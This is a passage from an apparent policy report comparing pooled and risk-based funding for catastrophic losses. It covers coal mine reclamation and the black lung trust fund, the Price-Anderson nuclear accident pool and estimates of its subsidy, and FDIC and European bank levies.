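| Seven eastern states, 2021 | $3.8 billion | $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion | 39 to 51 percent |
| West Virginia, 2024 | $1.1 billion | $2.3 billion to $3.6 billion | 31 to 48 percent |

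The first estimate is from Appalachian Voices, an environmental group, which found about 633,000 acres that needed cleanup. Its cost range works out to roughly $12,000 to $15,500 an acre. The group's author told Bloomberg Law that the federal government had no reliable estimate of its own (*Modern Coal Mines' Cleanup Has Big Unbudgeted Costs, Group Says*, 2021). The West Virginia figures count both bonds and the special reclamation fund.

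Taxpayers would have to cover the whole gap only if every operator failed, and many will reclaim their own land. But the more companies fail at once, the closer the cost to taxpayers would be to these totals.

Many operators are also slow to start reclamation. ABC News's *Hundreds of mines sit abandoned as overseeing agency faces staff shortages* (2026) reports that more than half of the country's 5,247 coal permits have had no production since 2000. Reclamation is under way at some of those sites, but hundreds have not been reclaimed. An idle mine brings in no money for cleanup, and the longer its operator delays, the more likely it is to go bankrupt before doing the work.

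In November 2026 GAO released another audit, also titled *Coal Mine Reclamation*, which found that OSMRE does not measure how long operators take to reclaim mines after production stops. OSMRE's staff had fallen from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026. In its *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), OSMRE asked for $427,000 more for the programs it runs directly, citing increased hazards at mines with forfeited bonds. It also proposed cutting $2.1 million from its evaluation of state programs, which oversee most mines.

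### The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund

Coal companies pay a separate tax for miners disabled by black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. The company that employed a miner is supposed to pay the benefits. The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays when the government cannot identify a liable company or the company does not pay, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026). It also generally pays while a company appeals.

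The black lung tax began at 50 cents a ton for underground coal and 25 cents for surface coal. Congress raised the rates to $1.10 and 55 cents in 1986, but they fell back to the original level in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* (2019). Congress restored the higher rates, let them lapse again at the end of 2021, and made them permanent in 2022. At these rates, the tax cannot exceed 4.4 percent of the coal's price. The rate is twice as high for underground coal as for surface coal, the reverse of the abandoned mine fee, because underground miners breathe more dust, but mines that control their dust well pay the same rate as those that don't.

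The fund ran a deficit every year from its start through 2019, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2019). It borrowed from the Treasury to pay benefits, then had to borrow more to repay its loans. Congress forgave or refinanced much of the debt, but by 2018 the fund had borrowed more than $6 billion in total and was spending about half its revenue on debt payments, Good Morning America reported.

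Today the tax covers the benefits themselves. In the 2025 fiscal year the fund took in $281 million and spent $185 million on benefits, according to the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2026). The remaining $96 million would cover 3 percent interest on only $3.2 billion of debt, without repaying any of the principal. Because the tax was too low in the early years, later coal companies, and possibly taxpayers, have to pay interest on the debt.

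The Congressional Research Service also blamed the fund's debt on falling coal production, bankruptcies and rising disease. Disease probably threatens the fund's future more than it explains its old debt, since the number of beneficiaries fell from nearly 57,000 in 2004 to about 22,500 in 2025. But *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026) cites a federal study from August 2026 that found black lung in 32 percent of veteran underground miners in Central Appalachia. Miners there now cut through more rock to reach thin coal seams, which releases toxic silica dust. They may claim benefits many years from now, when there is less coal to tax.

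Bankruptcies add to the fund's costs because some companies had self-insured against black lung claims, much as they had posted self-bonds for their land. When they failed, the fund took over the benefits. A 2024 Labor Department rule required self-insured companies to post security for their expected claims, but Perkins and colleagues found that the Trump administration was not enforcing the rule and was rolling it back.

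Members of Congress are arguing over whether the fund can afford larger benefits. A miner with no dependents receives about $9,500 a year. Representative Hal Rogers of Kentucky has warned that Democrats who want an increase would make taxpayers pay for it. King (2026), in *There's no excuse for not raising black lung benefits*, replied that coal companies should pay because they failed to protect their workers. King has the better argument about responsibility, but a tax on each ton will collect less as mining declines. Requiring companies to post security while they can still afford it would make them more likely to pay for the miners they employed.

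## Pooled accident coverage for nuclear reactors

American nuclear operators share accident costs through a pool that is much larger than the coal bond pools and, like them, collects most of its money after a loss. If a serious accident happens at any large reactor, the owners of all the others must help pay for the damage to the public. The arrangement grew out of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also limits the industry's liability.

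### Why companies held back in 1957

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but insurers had no record of reactor accidents on which to base prices. In 1956 they formed a pool that offered $60 million of liability coverage, with each insurer taking a share of every reactor's risk. No other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. A severe accident could still cost far more than $60 million, and utilities and equipment suppliers told Congress they would probably stay out of the business unless it limited their liability. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald et al., 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the NRC, recounts this history.

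Under the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, an operator bought $60 million of insurance and the government promised to pay the next $500 million. Nobody owed victims anything beyond that $560 million. The government charged about $90,000 a year to cover a large reactor. Those fees would have covered one full $500 million payout for about every 5,600 years of reactor operation.

In 1975 Congress began moving the government's share to the industry. If an accident caused more damage than private insurance covered, the owner of every large reactor would owe up to $5 million. This is a retrospective premium, a payment that members of a pool owe only after one of them has an accident. Each new reactor added $5 million to the pool and took $5 million off the government's promise. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, by which time private insurers were offering $160 million:

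$160 million + 80 × $5 million = $560 million

From then on the government owed nothing for large reactors, and the liability limit rose with the size of the pool. Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and the NRC now adjusts it for inflation. In 2024 Congress extended the system to new reactors through 2065, a 40-year extension that was twice as long as any before it.

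### What the layers add up to

The current figures come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors, about $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners, about $7.9 million each | $0.75 billion |
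| Anything more | Whoever Congress chooses | Not fixed |

The 95 reactors are the 94 now operating and a closed one in California that is still in the pool. Without the surcharge, which applies only if a court finds that the damage may exceed the first two layers, the sum is:

total cover = first layer + number of reactors × premium

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.158 billion ≈ $15.5 billion

The surcharge brings it to about $16.3 billion. If ten reactors closed and left the pool, the total would fall by about $1.7 billion.

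Victims would have to wait for much of this money. To protect owners' finances, the law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, or about $2.3 billion for the whole pool. Paying $158 million at that rate takes seven annual installments. In the first year, insurance and premiums together could provide at most about $2.8 billion.

Some owners might also fail to pay, especially if regulators closed similar reactors after the accident and cut off their income. American Nuclear Insurers, the insurance pool that runs this layer, will advance up to $30 million to cover defaults after one accident, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. That is little more than one reactor's annual installment.

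If damages exceed the limit, the Act commits Congress to consider further compensation but does not identify a source of money. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates that the American industry would owe up to $47.8 billion for a similar accident, because owners would owe premiums for each of the three reactors.

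Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the pool. Their operators buy at most $74 million of insurance, and the government covers damage above that up to the original $560 million. A plant with several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts can count as a single reactor, so the owner of six 120-megawatt units would owe at most $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million.

### Making a claim

Price-Anderson channels the duty to pay for an accident to the reactor's operator, whose coverage also protects anyone else who might be liable. A victim can claim from the operator without working out which company made the mistake. After an ordinary industrial accident, the operator, the designer and the maker of a faulty valve may all blame one another. Channeling also let insurers put all the coverage they could offer into one policy per site. Otherwise every supplier would have wanted its own policy, and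 one accident could have triggered dozens of them.

If the NRC decides that an accident is severe enough, the operator also loses most of its legal defenses. A claimant then has to prove an injury or loss, its cost, and that radioactive material from the plant caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Congress added this waiver in 1966 but let operators reject claims made more than ten years after the accident. It extended this limit to 20 years in 1975 and removed it in 1988. Claimants now have three years from when they discover an injury and its cause, which matters because cancer can take decades to appear. Proving that radiation caused a particular cancer can still be very difficult.

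One federal court handles all the claims from an accident. It must approve a plan for dividing the money before payments exceed 15 percent of the total, so that early claimants do not use up what later victims will need. Most people would have no other source of compensation, because ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents.

Between 1957 and 2018, insurers paid about $522 million over 243 alleged incidents. The largest was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return any they didn't spend, which some did. The insurers also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families. The last lawsuit over the accident ended in 2003. The total for the accident was $71 million, including $29 million in legal and other expenses,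 well below the $140 million of private insurance then available.

No American accident since has exceeded the first layer either, so owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium. Private insurance has worked well, but only in a fairly mild accident.

### Estimating the subsidy

Critics object to the limit on liability more than to the pool. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) argues that the limit makes adequate insurance unnecessary for operators. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, wants Congress to repeal the Act and privatize the regulation of nuclear safety and insurance.

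The Congressional Budget Office defines the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full coverage and the premium for coverage up to the limit. Nobody sells full coverage, so economists have had to guess its price from the insurance that operators do buy.

*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) estimates what insurance above the liability limit would cost. The estimate uses a curve that gives a probability for every size of accident, fitted to the premium for the first $160 million of coverage and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident.

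Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment published under the same title, found that the earlier paper had misread the insurance policies. They explained the error further in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000). Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that insurers paid only for accidents that did less than $160 million of damage in total. In fact, insurers pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large. The curve should therefore satisfy these two conditions for each reactor:

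expected yearly damage from accidents under $160 million + $160 million × yearly chance of a larger accident = $280,000

yearly chance of an accident above $10 billion = 0.0000008

The first paper left out the part about larger accidents. Small accidents then had to account for the whole premium, so the curve made accidents look too frequent. Correcting this cut the estimates by a factor of four to ten:

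| Subsidy per reactor per year | With the $560 million limit | With the 1988 limit of about $7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |

For a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time, $22 million is about 0.28 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly three times the old nuclear waste fee. The corrected figure is about 0.03 cents. The difference matters because people used the first estimate in policy debates. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, the federal Energy Information Administration relied on it in 1992.

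The correction was right, but the corrected number is still unreliable. At the NRC's probability, even a $100 billion accident would add only $80,000 a year to expected damage. Most of the $2.3 million must therefore come from the shape of the curve, for which there is almost no evidence. For a Canadian reactor, Heyes and Liston-Heyes tried ten assumptions about the worst case, and the estimated subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year.

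In a 2002 article in *Regulation*, the Cato Institute's magazine, Anthony Heyes disowned the precision of both papers. Their method assumes that insurers know the true odds of an accident and that economists can infer those odds from the premiums. Heyes thought that nobody knew them, which he called "symmetric ignorance." He guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The top of that range is certainly too high, because across 95 reactors it would mean about $225 billion of uncovered damage in an average year, more than two Fukushimas.

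None of these estimates uses today's limit of $16.3 billion. Consumer prices are about 2.7 times what they were in 1988, so that limit is worth somewhat less than $7 billion was in 1988.

### Whether the limit makes operators less careful

The limit on nuclear operators' liability, like the limit on tanker owners' liability for spills, in theory gives operators too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Heyes and Liston-Heyes pointed out that it also gives them less reason to contain an accident already under way, because they pay nothing for damage beyond the limit.

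The pool weakens the incentive to prevent accidents even when the damage is below the limit. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. Private insurance pays $500 million, and reactor owners owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. A company whose only reactor had the accident pays 1 percent of the damage, the same as a careful company with one reactor elsewhere.

However, an accident could also destroy the operator's own plant. Cleaning up Three Mile Island's damaged reactor cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid for claims from the public. On-site insurance now covers much of the cost of such a cleanup, but an operator would still lose years of income from the reactor. Heyes accepted that these losses would be enormous but noted that they would be far smaller than the $100 billion a worst-case accident might cost other people. Operators therefore have strong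 financial reasons to prevent meltdowns, but weaker ones to spend extra on protecting the public if a meltdown occurs.

Defenders of the Act say victims would be worse off without it. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), an industry body, argued that compensation would be slower, less predictable and possibly inadequate. According to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, Rothwell, who helped produce the first subsidy estimate, later concluded that the industry had received no direct subsidy and that the Act protected the public better than ordinary liability would. Under ordinary liability, victims can collect only until the company goes bankrupt.

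How good this defense is depends on who owns the reactor:

| Accident and owner | Victims collect without the Act | Victims collect under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion of damage, owner worth $5 billion | $5.5 billion | $12 billion, over about five years |
| $40 billion of damage, owner worth $40 billion | $40 billion | $16.3 billion, plus anything Congress adds |

The table assumes that both owners have $500 million of insurance and that victims could collect everything else the company is worth. The pool helps people harmed by a company with few assets, but the liability limit leaves those harmed by a rich company with less than they could otherwise collect. Congress could keep the pool and let victims sue the responsible operator for any damages the pool doesn't cover.

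The industry says it would not build new reactors without the liability limit. Heyes replied that this may be true but does not justify the limit, since any activity that depends on a subsidy would shrink without one. Someone has to show that the reactors are worth the risk to the public. Heyes's reply seems right, and the industry's argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the subsidy is trivial. If companies would not build reactors without the limit, it has a large effect on the level of nuclear activity, whatever its effect on how much care operators take.

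### Peer monitoring after Three Mile Island

In the $10 billion example, the owners of the other 94 reactors pay $9.4 billion for a mistake at someone else's plant. They have reason to want every plant run well, but each owner has little incentive to pay for inspections that mostly benefit the others.

After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and spread good practices across the industry. Trout, who wants frontier developers to carry similar insurance, cites research that found INPO very effective. In one case, a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored warnings, and INPO helped force them out by taking those warnings to the company's board and the NRC.

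Insurance requirements make it hard for utilities to avoid joining INPO. The NRC requires each site to carry $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up the plant after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own, currently sells this insurance, and it requires its members to join INPO. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators.

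The retrospective premiums probably explain only a small part of this. They had existed since 1975, but the utilities founded INPO only after the 1979 accident, when the most an owner could owe for another company's accident was $5 million per reactor. The expected cost is small even at today's rates. Suppose each of the other 94 reactors has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a $10 billion accident, the more pessimistic of the two probabilities that Heyes and Liston-Heyes used for a worst-case accident in Canada. An owner would then expect to pay:

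94 × 0.00001 × $100 million = $94,000 a year per reactor

That is a weak reason for a utility to let competitors inspect its plant. A stronger reason was probably the fear that another accident would reduce public support and bring stricter regulation. Trout names both among the conditions that made self-regulation work. NEIL gives utilities a more direct financial interest in each other's safety, because they share the cost of wrecked plants. But they need its coverage partly because the NRC requires it, and they take INPO's warnings more seriously because the NRC can act on them.

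The effects of the pool, INPO and federal regulation are hard to separate precisely because American plants have had all three at once for more than forty years. The most likely explanation is that regulation and the shock of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident produced most of the safety improvement, while the mutual insurer helped keep every operator involved.

### Pricing with almost no data

Arceneaux and colleagues, drawing largely on material from American Nuclear Insurers, report that insurers set nuclear premiums mainly by "underwriting judgment." Insurers consider the reactor's type, size, containment and operating record, and the people and property nearby. Size and location usually matter most. An operator with a good record gets a discount and one with a bad record pays more, so premiums for the first layer are partly risk-based, while those for the second layer are flat.

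An early actuarial paper, *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, described public fear of radiation as the hardest factor to assess. The paper's concern was reasonable, since personal injury lawsuits multiplied after 1979, many of them about routine releases rather than accidents.

Insurers knew little about the risk, so they charged more than they expected to need and refunded part of it later. They place about 75 percent of each premium in a reserve, hold it for ten years and then return an amount that depends on the whole industry's claims. Operators got back 92 percent of the reserve premiums they paid in 2008 but only 21.5 percent of those they paid in 1989. For 1957 through 2008, refunds came to about 62 percent of reserve premiums. The insurers keep the investment income, which provides about half of what they earn from these risks.

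This has kept the market steady. After Three Mile Island, insurers raised coverage from $140 million to $160 million with only modest price increases. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they raised it from $200 million to $300 million, though several insurers left the pool. The refunds suggest that premiums have comfortably covered ordinary claims. In 2025, the average site paid about $1.5 million for $500 million of coverage. Across roughly 55 sites, those premiums would cover one total loss every six years, before expenses and refunds, and no site has ever had a total loss.

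The same record provides little evidence about whether insurers could price a catastrophe. If each of 95 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic accident each year, the chance of going 50 years without one would still be about 62 percent. If the annual chance per reactor were one in a million, a clean record would be almost certain. An insurer therefore cannot tell from 50 good years which rate is closer to the truth, although the fair premium would be a hundred times higher at the first rate than at the second.

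Experience has not made insurers much more willing to cover reactor accidents. The $60 million in coverage they offered in 1957 was worth about $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $500 million they offer today. Nearly all the growth in coverage since then has come from reactor owners' promise to pay after an accident.

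## Risk-based charges on banks

The premiums that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charges banks are the main example of a risk-based levy. The FDIC repays depositors when an American bank fails, and it has used its experience of past failures to charge riskier banks more. Bank failures are much more common than nuclear accidents, which have been too rare for insurers to learn what to charge for covering a catastrophe.

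### Sixty years at one rate

When Congress created the FDIC in 1933, it required every bank to pay the same rate, about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits, though rebates lowered the real cost for decades. A bank with $1 billion of deposits owed about $830,000 a year before rebates, whether it lent to established businesses or to property speculators. The bank's owners kept the profit if the speculation paid off, but the FDIC covered much of the loss if it failed. Depositors had little reason to watch the bank because their money was safe either way. Economic Commentary, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, counted at least two dozen proposals for risk-based premiums in 1986.

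Savings and loan associations, which mostly made home loans, had a separate federal insurer that also charged a flat rate. Many associations became insolvent around 1980, when interest rates rose above what their old fixed-rate mortgages earned. Regulators let hundreds of them stay open. Their owners had nothing left to lose, and could attract insured deposits by offering high interest and put the money into risky property deals. The losses bankrupted the insurer, which Congress abolished in 1989. FDIC economists later put the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion.

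The flat premium made these bets cheaper, but it was probably not the main cause. A higher premium would not have restrained an owner who expected to lose the association anyway, and closing insolvent associations sooner would have been more effective.

The FDIC's own fund for banks was also insolvent by 1991, after spending $18 billion of reserves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deposit Insurance*. To refill it, Congress and the FDIC raised the rate to 12 basis points in 1990 and to 23 in 1993, according to an FDIC article. As a result, careful banks paid nearly three times the pre-1990 rate because other banks had failed.

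### Charging by risk

In 1991 Congress ordered the FDIC to base premiums on risk, and the first such system began in 1993. It sorted banks into nine groups by their capital and their examination rating. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the FDIC lose anything. Government examiners rate each bank from 1 (strongest) to 5, and the rating is called CAMELS after what it covers: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

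Garnett, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*, compared these groups with the banks that later failed. The groups ranked banks well, but the premiums differed much less than the risks did:

| Group | Premium, basis points | Share that failed within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Safest, 1993 system | 23 | 0.77% |
| Riskiest, 1993 system | 31 | 28.84% |
| Safest, 2007 system | 5 | 0.51% |
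| Riskiest, 2007 system | 43 | 60.60% |

The failure rates for the 1993 system use bank data from 1985 to 2000, and those for the 2007 system use data from 2007 to 2012. Under the 1993 system, the riskiest banks were about 37 times as likely to fail as the safest but paid only 35 percent more. The FDIC undercharged them deliberately, because a fair premium could have pushed a weak bank into failure and left the fund to cover the losses. The FDIC also needed a lot of revenue, and most of the banks that could provide it were in the safest group.

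From 1996, Congress barred the FDIC from charging well-rated, well-capitalized banks whenever its insurance fund held at least 1.25 percent of insured deposits. About 95 percent of banks paid nothing for roughly ten years, and more than 1,100 new banks acquired insurance on $262 billion of deposits without paying a premium. Shaffer criticized the change early on in *Deposit Insurance Pricing*, arguing that the high premiums of the early 1990s were an overreaction to past losses and that the cut to almost zero was also an overreaction. In 2006, shortly before the worst banking crisis since the 1930s, Congress let the FDIC charge every bank again.

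### What a bank pays now

A bank's annual premium is:

(average total assets − average tangible equity) × rate

Tangible equity is the owners' stake, excluding assets such as goodwill that would be worth little if the bank failed. Subtracting it from total assets leaves roughly everything the bank owes. Until 2011 the FDIC charged only for domestic deposits, so a large bank could lower its bill by borrowing in other ways. Banks with more than $10 billion of assets held 80 percent of the industry's assets but paid 70 percent of the premiums. Under the new base, their share of premiums rose to about 80 percent.

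The FDIC calculates the rate for these large banks from a scorecard. Examiners' ratings make up 30 percent of a bank's performance score. Another 50 percent reflects how well the bank could withstand losses on its assets, based on its capital, earnings, loan quality and concentration in risky lending. The last 20 percent reflects how well it could withstand a loss of funding. The FDIC combines the performance score with an estimate of its own losses if the bank failed, and it can adjust the result for risks the scorecard misses.

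The score gives an initial rate of 5 to 32 basis points under the schedule that took effect in January 2023, set out in the FDIC's *Historical Information on Assessment Rates* (2024). A bank can get a discount of up to half its initial rate, and no more than 5 basis points, for long-term unsecured debt, whose holders lose money before the FDIC does. A bank that relies on deposits gathered by brokers can pay up to 10 basis points more. Two banks that each have $100 billion of assets and $10 billion of tangible equity could receive these bills:

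| Bank | Rate, basis points | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Safest score, full discount | 2.5 | $22.5 million |
| Safest score, no adjustment | 5 | $45 million |
| Riskiest score, no adjustment | 32 | $288 million |
| Riskiest score, full surcharge | 42 | $378 million |

The riskiest bank pays almost 17 times as much as the safest, so it has a substantial reason to improve. But it may still be paying too little. Suppose its failure would cost the FDIC $10 billion. A 60.6 percent chance of failing within five years works out to about 17 percent a year, and a fair premium would be $1.7 billion, more than four times the maximum. (That failure rate comes mostly from small banks, so this is only a rough guide.)

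The FDIC sets a target for the fund as a whole as a share of insured deposits. The legal minimum is 1.35 percent, and the FDIC's long-term target for 2026 is 2 percent, according to Reg Report's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025). If the fund falls below the minimum, the FDIC must adopt a plan to restore it within eight years. The fund fell below the minimum in 2020, when deposits grew quickly during the pandemic, and this led to the 2023 rate increase.

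The Deposit Insurance Fund held $150.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 1.40 percent of insured deposits, according to the FDIC. A 2 percent ratio would have required a balance of about $214 billion. The FDIC (2026) reported that the ratio was 1.48 percent by the second quarter of 2026, when the agency had already proposed lowering the rates it charges banks. ABA Banking Journal (2026) put the savings to banks at about $4 billion, roughly a third of their annual payments to the fund.

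Part of that proposal would reward specific preparations for failure. Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026) explains that a large bank could save half a basis point by showing that it can assemble, within 48 hours, the documents a buyer would need, and another half basis point by giving the FDIC temporary access to its data. For the bank in the example, each discount would be worth $4.5 million a year. The FDIC would only have to check whether the bank had passed the test or provided the access, not estimate how much safer it had become.

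### The failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022. Its deposits came mostly from technology companies and their investors, and it had put much of that money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured because they exceeded the FDIC's $250,000 limit. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day, and closed Signature Bank in New York two days later.

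The FDIC does not publish individual banks' rates, which depend partly on confidential ratings. The industry average was 3.8 basis points before the 2023 increase, according to Federal Financial Analytics (2022). At that rate, Silicon Valley Bank would have owed about $74 million a year in premiums. The FDIC first estimated that the bank's failure would cost $20 billion, equal to about 270 years of those premiums.

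Silicon Valley Bank's rate was probably far below the maximum. Examiners had marked down its management in 2022 but still rated the bank satisfactory overall. The scorecard counted ordinary checking deposits as stable funding even when they were uninsured, although those were the deposits that customers rushed to withdraw. Accounting and capital rules also let the bank leave the losses on its bonds out of its reported capital. The FDIC had designed the scorecard after a crisis caused largely by bad loans, which were not Silicon Valley Bank's problem.

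Uninsured depositors normally share the losses when a bank fails, but the government feared that runs would spread and used an emergency power, the systemic risk exception, to protect all the deposits at both banks. As of September 2025, the FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured deposits had cost $16.7 billion. First Republic's failure in May 2023 cost the fund an estimated $13 billion, but the FDIC sold that bank to JPMorgan Chase without using the exception.

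The law requires the industry to repay losses caused by the exception, as Hill (2025), in *Interim Final Rule to Amend Special Assessment Collection*, noted. The FDIC charged banks according to the uninsured deposits they had held at the end of 2022, leaving out the first $5 billion. It expected about 114 banking groups to pay, and none with less than $5 billion of assets. The quarterly rate was 3.36 basis points for the first seven payments. The FDIC (2025) cut the eighth, due in March 2026, to 2.97 to avoid collecting too much. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits therefore paid:

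$100 billion × (7 × 0.0336% + 0.0297%) ≈ $265 million

This charge did not depend on how well each bank managed its risks. The justification was that banks with many uninsured deposits had gained most when the government stopped the runs. The FDIC based the charge on deposits from before the failures, so a bank could not reduce its bill by changing its behavior afterward. The two failed banks paid nothing toward it, although the FDIC recovered what it could from selling their assets.

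### Europe's resolution fund

After the 2008 crisis, European governments wanted large banks to pay for future failures in advance. The Single Resolution Fund covers the countries in the EU's banking union, which includes the whole euro area. The fund is separate from deposit insurance and helps the authorities keep a failing bank's essential services running while they sell or restructure it. They can usually use it only after shareholders and creditors have absorbed losses equal to at least 8 percent of the bank's liabilities.

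The law gave the fund eight years, from 2016 through 2023, to reach at least 1 percent of the insured deposits in those countries. Each year the Single Resolution Board, which runs the fund, decided how much to collect in total and divided it among the banks:

bank's contribution = year's total × (its base × its risk multiplier) ÷ (sum of base × multiplier for all banks)

The base is the bank's liabilities minus its own capital and insured deposits. The multiplier runs from 0.8 for the safest banks to 1.5 for the riskiest. Half of the multiplier depends on measures such as capital and leverage. The rest depends on funding, importance to the financial system and other indicators, including trading activity and past government support. Small banks pay a fixed sum instead.

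Among banks with the same base, the riskiest pays less than twice as much as the safest (1.5 ÷ 0.8 = 1.875), a much smaller gap than in the FDIC's schedule. The European formula divides a fixed total, so a bank saves money by becoming safer than its competitors. If every bank cut its multiplier by 10 percent, no bank's bill would change. A bank also cannot check its bill without confidential data about the others, which led to years of lawsuits. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the method but annulled one German bank's bill because the Board had not explained it well enough.

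The fund held about €78 billion at the end of 2023, enough to meet its target, and the Board collected no regular contributions in 2024 or 2025. Collection can resume if the fund falls below 1 percent of insured deposits, either because of a payout or because those deposits grow. Meanwhile, a bank that takes more risk owes nothing extra to the fund, much as most American banks owed nothing for extra risk between 1996 and 2006.

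### Britain's bank levy

Britain introduced its bank levy in 2011. It is a tax with a risk-related base, and the money goes into the government's general budget rather than a dedicated fund. The levy applies to a bank's liabilities above £20 billion, excluding insured deposits and the bank's highest-quality capital. Since 2021 the rate has been 0.10 percent on short-term liabilities and 0.05 percent on equity and debts due in more than a year, because lenders who can withdraw their money quickly are more likely to cause a run.

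A bank with £100 billion of taxable liabilities above the allowance owes £100 million if they are all short-term and £50 million if they are all long-term. The levy does not depend on what the bank does with the money, so a cautious lender and a reckless one with the same funding pay the same amount.

The government also set a revenue target, originally about £2.5 billion a year, and repeatedly raised the rate to meet it. The main rate reached 0.21 percent in 2015, before the government began cutting it and added a separate tax on bank profits. A corrective tax should raise less money as banks become safer. Raising the rate to replace lost revenue made sense for the budget but had little to do with the remaining risk.

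### Why Congress rejected a prefunded pool

The United States came close to creating a fund like Europe's. In December 2009 the House passed a bill that would have charged large financial companies up to $150 billion in advance to pay for closing any that failed. The Senate's version had a $50 billion fund. FDIC chair Sheila Bair supported collecting the money in advance, while Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner preferred to charge the industry after a failure.

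Senate Republicans, led by Mitch McConnell, called the Senate version a bailout fund. They argued that lenders would see a standing fund as a sign that the government intended to rescue large companies, so they would charge those companies less and worry less about their risks. That would be moral hazard among lenders as well as companies. The label was popular less than two years after the bank rescues of 2008, and in May 2010 the Senate voted 93 to 5 for a compromise that removed the fund.

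Under the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law that July, the FDIC can instead borrow from the Treasury to wind down a large financial company. It repays the loan by selling the company's assets. If that is not enough, it must first take back any extra payments it made to favored creditors and then charge other large financial companies, normally within five years. The charge must take their risk into account. Shareholders can be paid only after everyone else, and the law prohibits losses to taxpayers.

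The moral hazard argument against the Senate's fund was weaker than it sounded, because the fund could only have paid to close a company, not to rescue its owners. Some creditors might still have received more than in an ordinary bankruptcy, but that is also true under the final law, which lets the FDIC pay them with borrowed money. Lenders' expectations of a rescue depend much more on whom the government will pay than on whether it has already collected the money.

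A better argument for prefunding was the usual drawback of ex post funding, which is that the failed company escapes the charge and its competitors pay. With banks, the timing can also hurt borrowers, because the surviving banks may have to pay during a recession, when they have the least money to lend.

However, an advance fund may be too small. In the 2008 crisis, the government committed as much as $182 billion to one insurance company, AIG, more than three times the Senate's proposed fund. The FDIC's prefunded pool still ended 2009 about $21 billion in deficit. That year the FDIC charged banks a special assessment and also raised about $46 billion by having them pay three years of regular premiums in advance. The prepayment gave it cash without reducing banks' profits all at once, because they could spread the expense over the three years.

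In 2023 the FDIC used both methods. It paid depositors at once from the existing fund and borrowed money, waited until the panic had passed, and then spread the special assessment over two years. This approach answered much of the objection to charging surviving banks during a crisis, though it worked partly because those banks were healthy. It also depended on the government's credit. The FDIC, describing its role as an insurer, concluded from the failures of private and state deposit insurance that only the federal government has enough money to back the system.

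### How regulators can rate a bank

The FDIC can charge by risk because it has detailed information about each bank. Every bank files a detailed financial report each quarter on a standard form, so the FDIC can compare the same ratios across the more than 4,200 banks it insures. Examiners also work inside banks and see problems that the accounts omit. In 1993 the FDIC rejected a system based only on published figures because it thought examiners had better information. It kept capital in the formula partly so that a weak bank could lower its premium by raising more capital, without waiting for another examination.

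When the FDIC revised its formula for small banks in 2016, it had data from hundreds of bank failures over two crises. Garnett and colleagues report how well the old and new formulas would have ranked banks by risk, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 means every failed bank ranked as riskier than every survivor. On data from 2006, just before the crisis, the old formula scored 0.35 and the new one 0.70. Some of this improvement is hindsight, since the FDIC built the new formula partly from the failures it was tested on.

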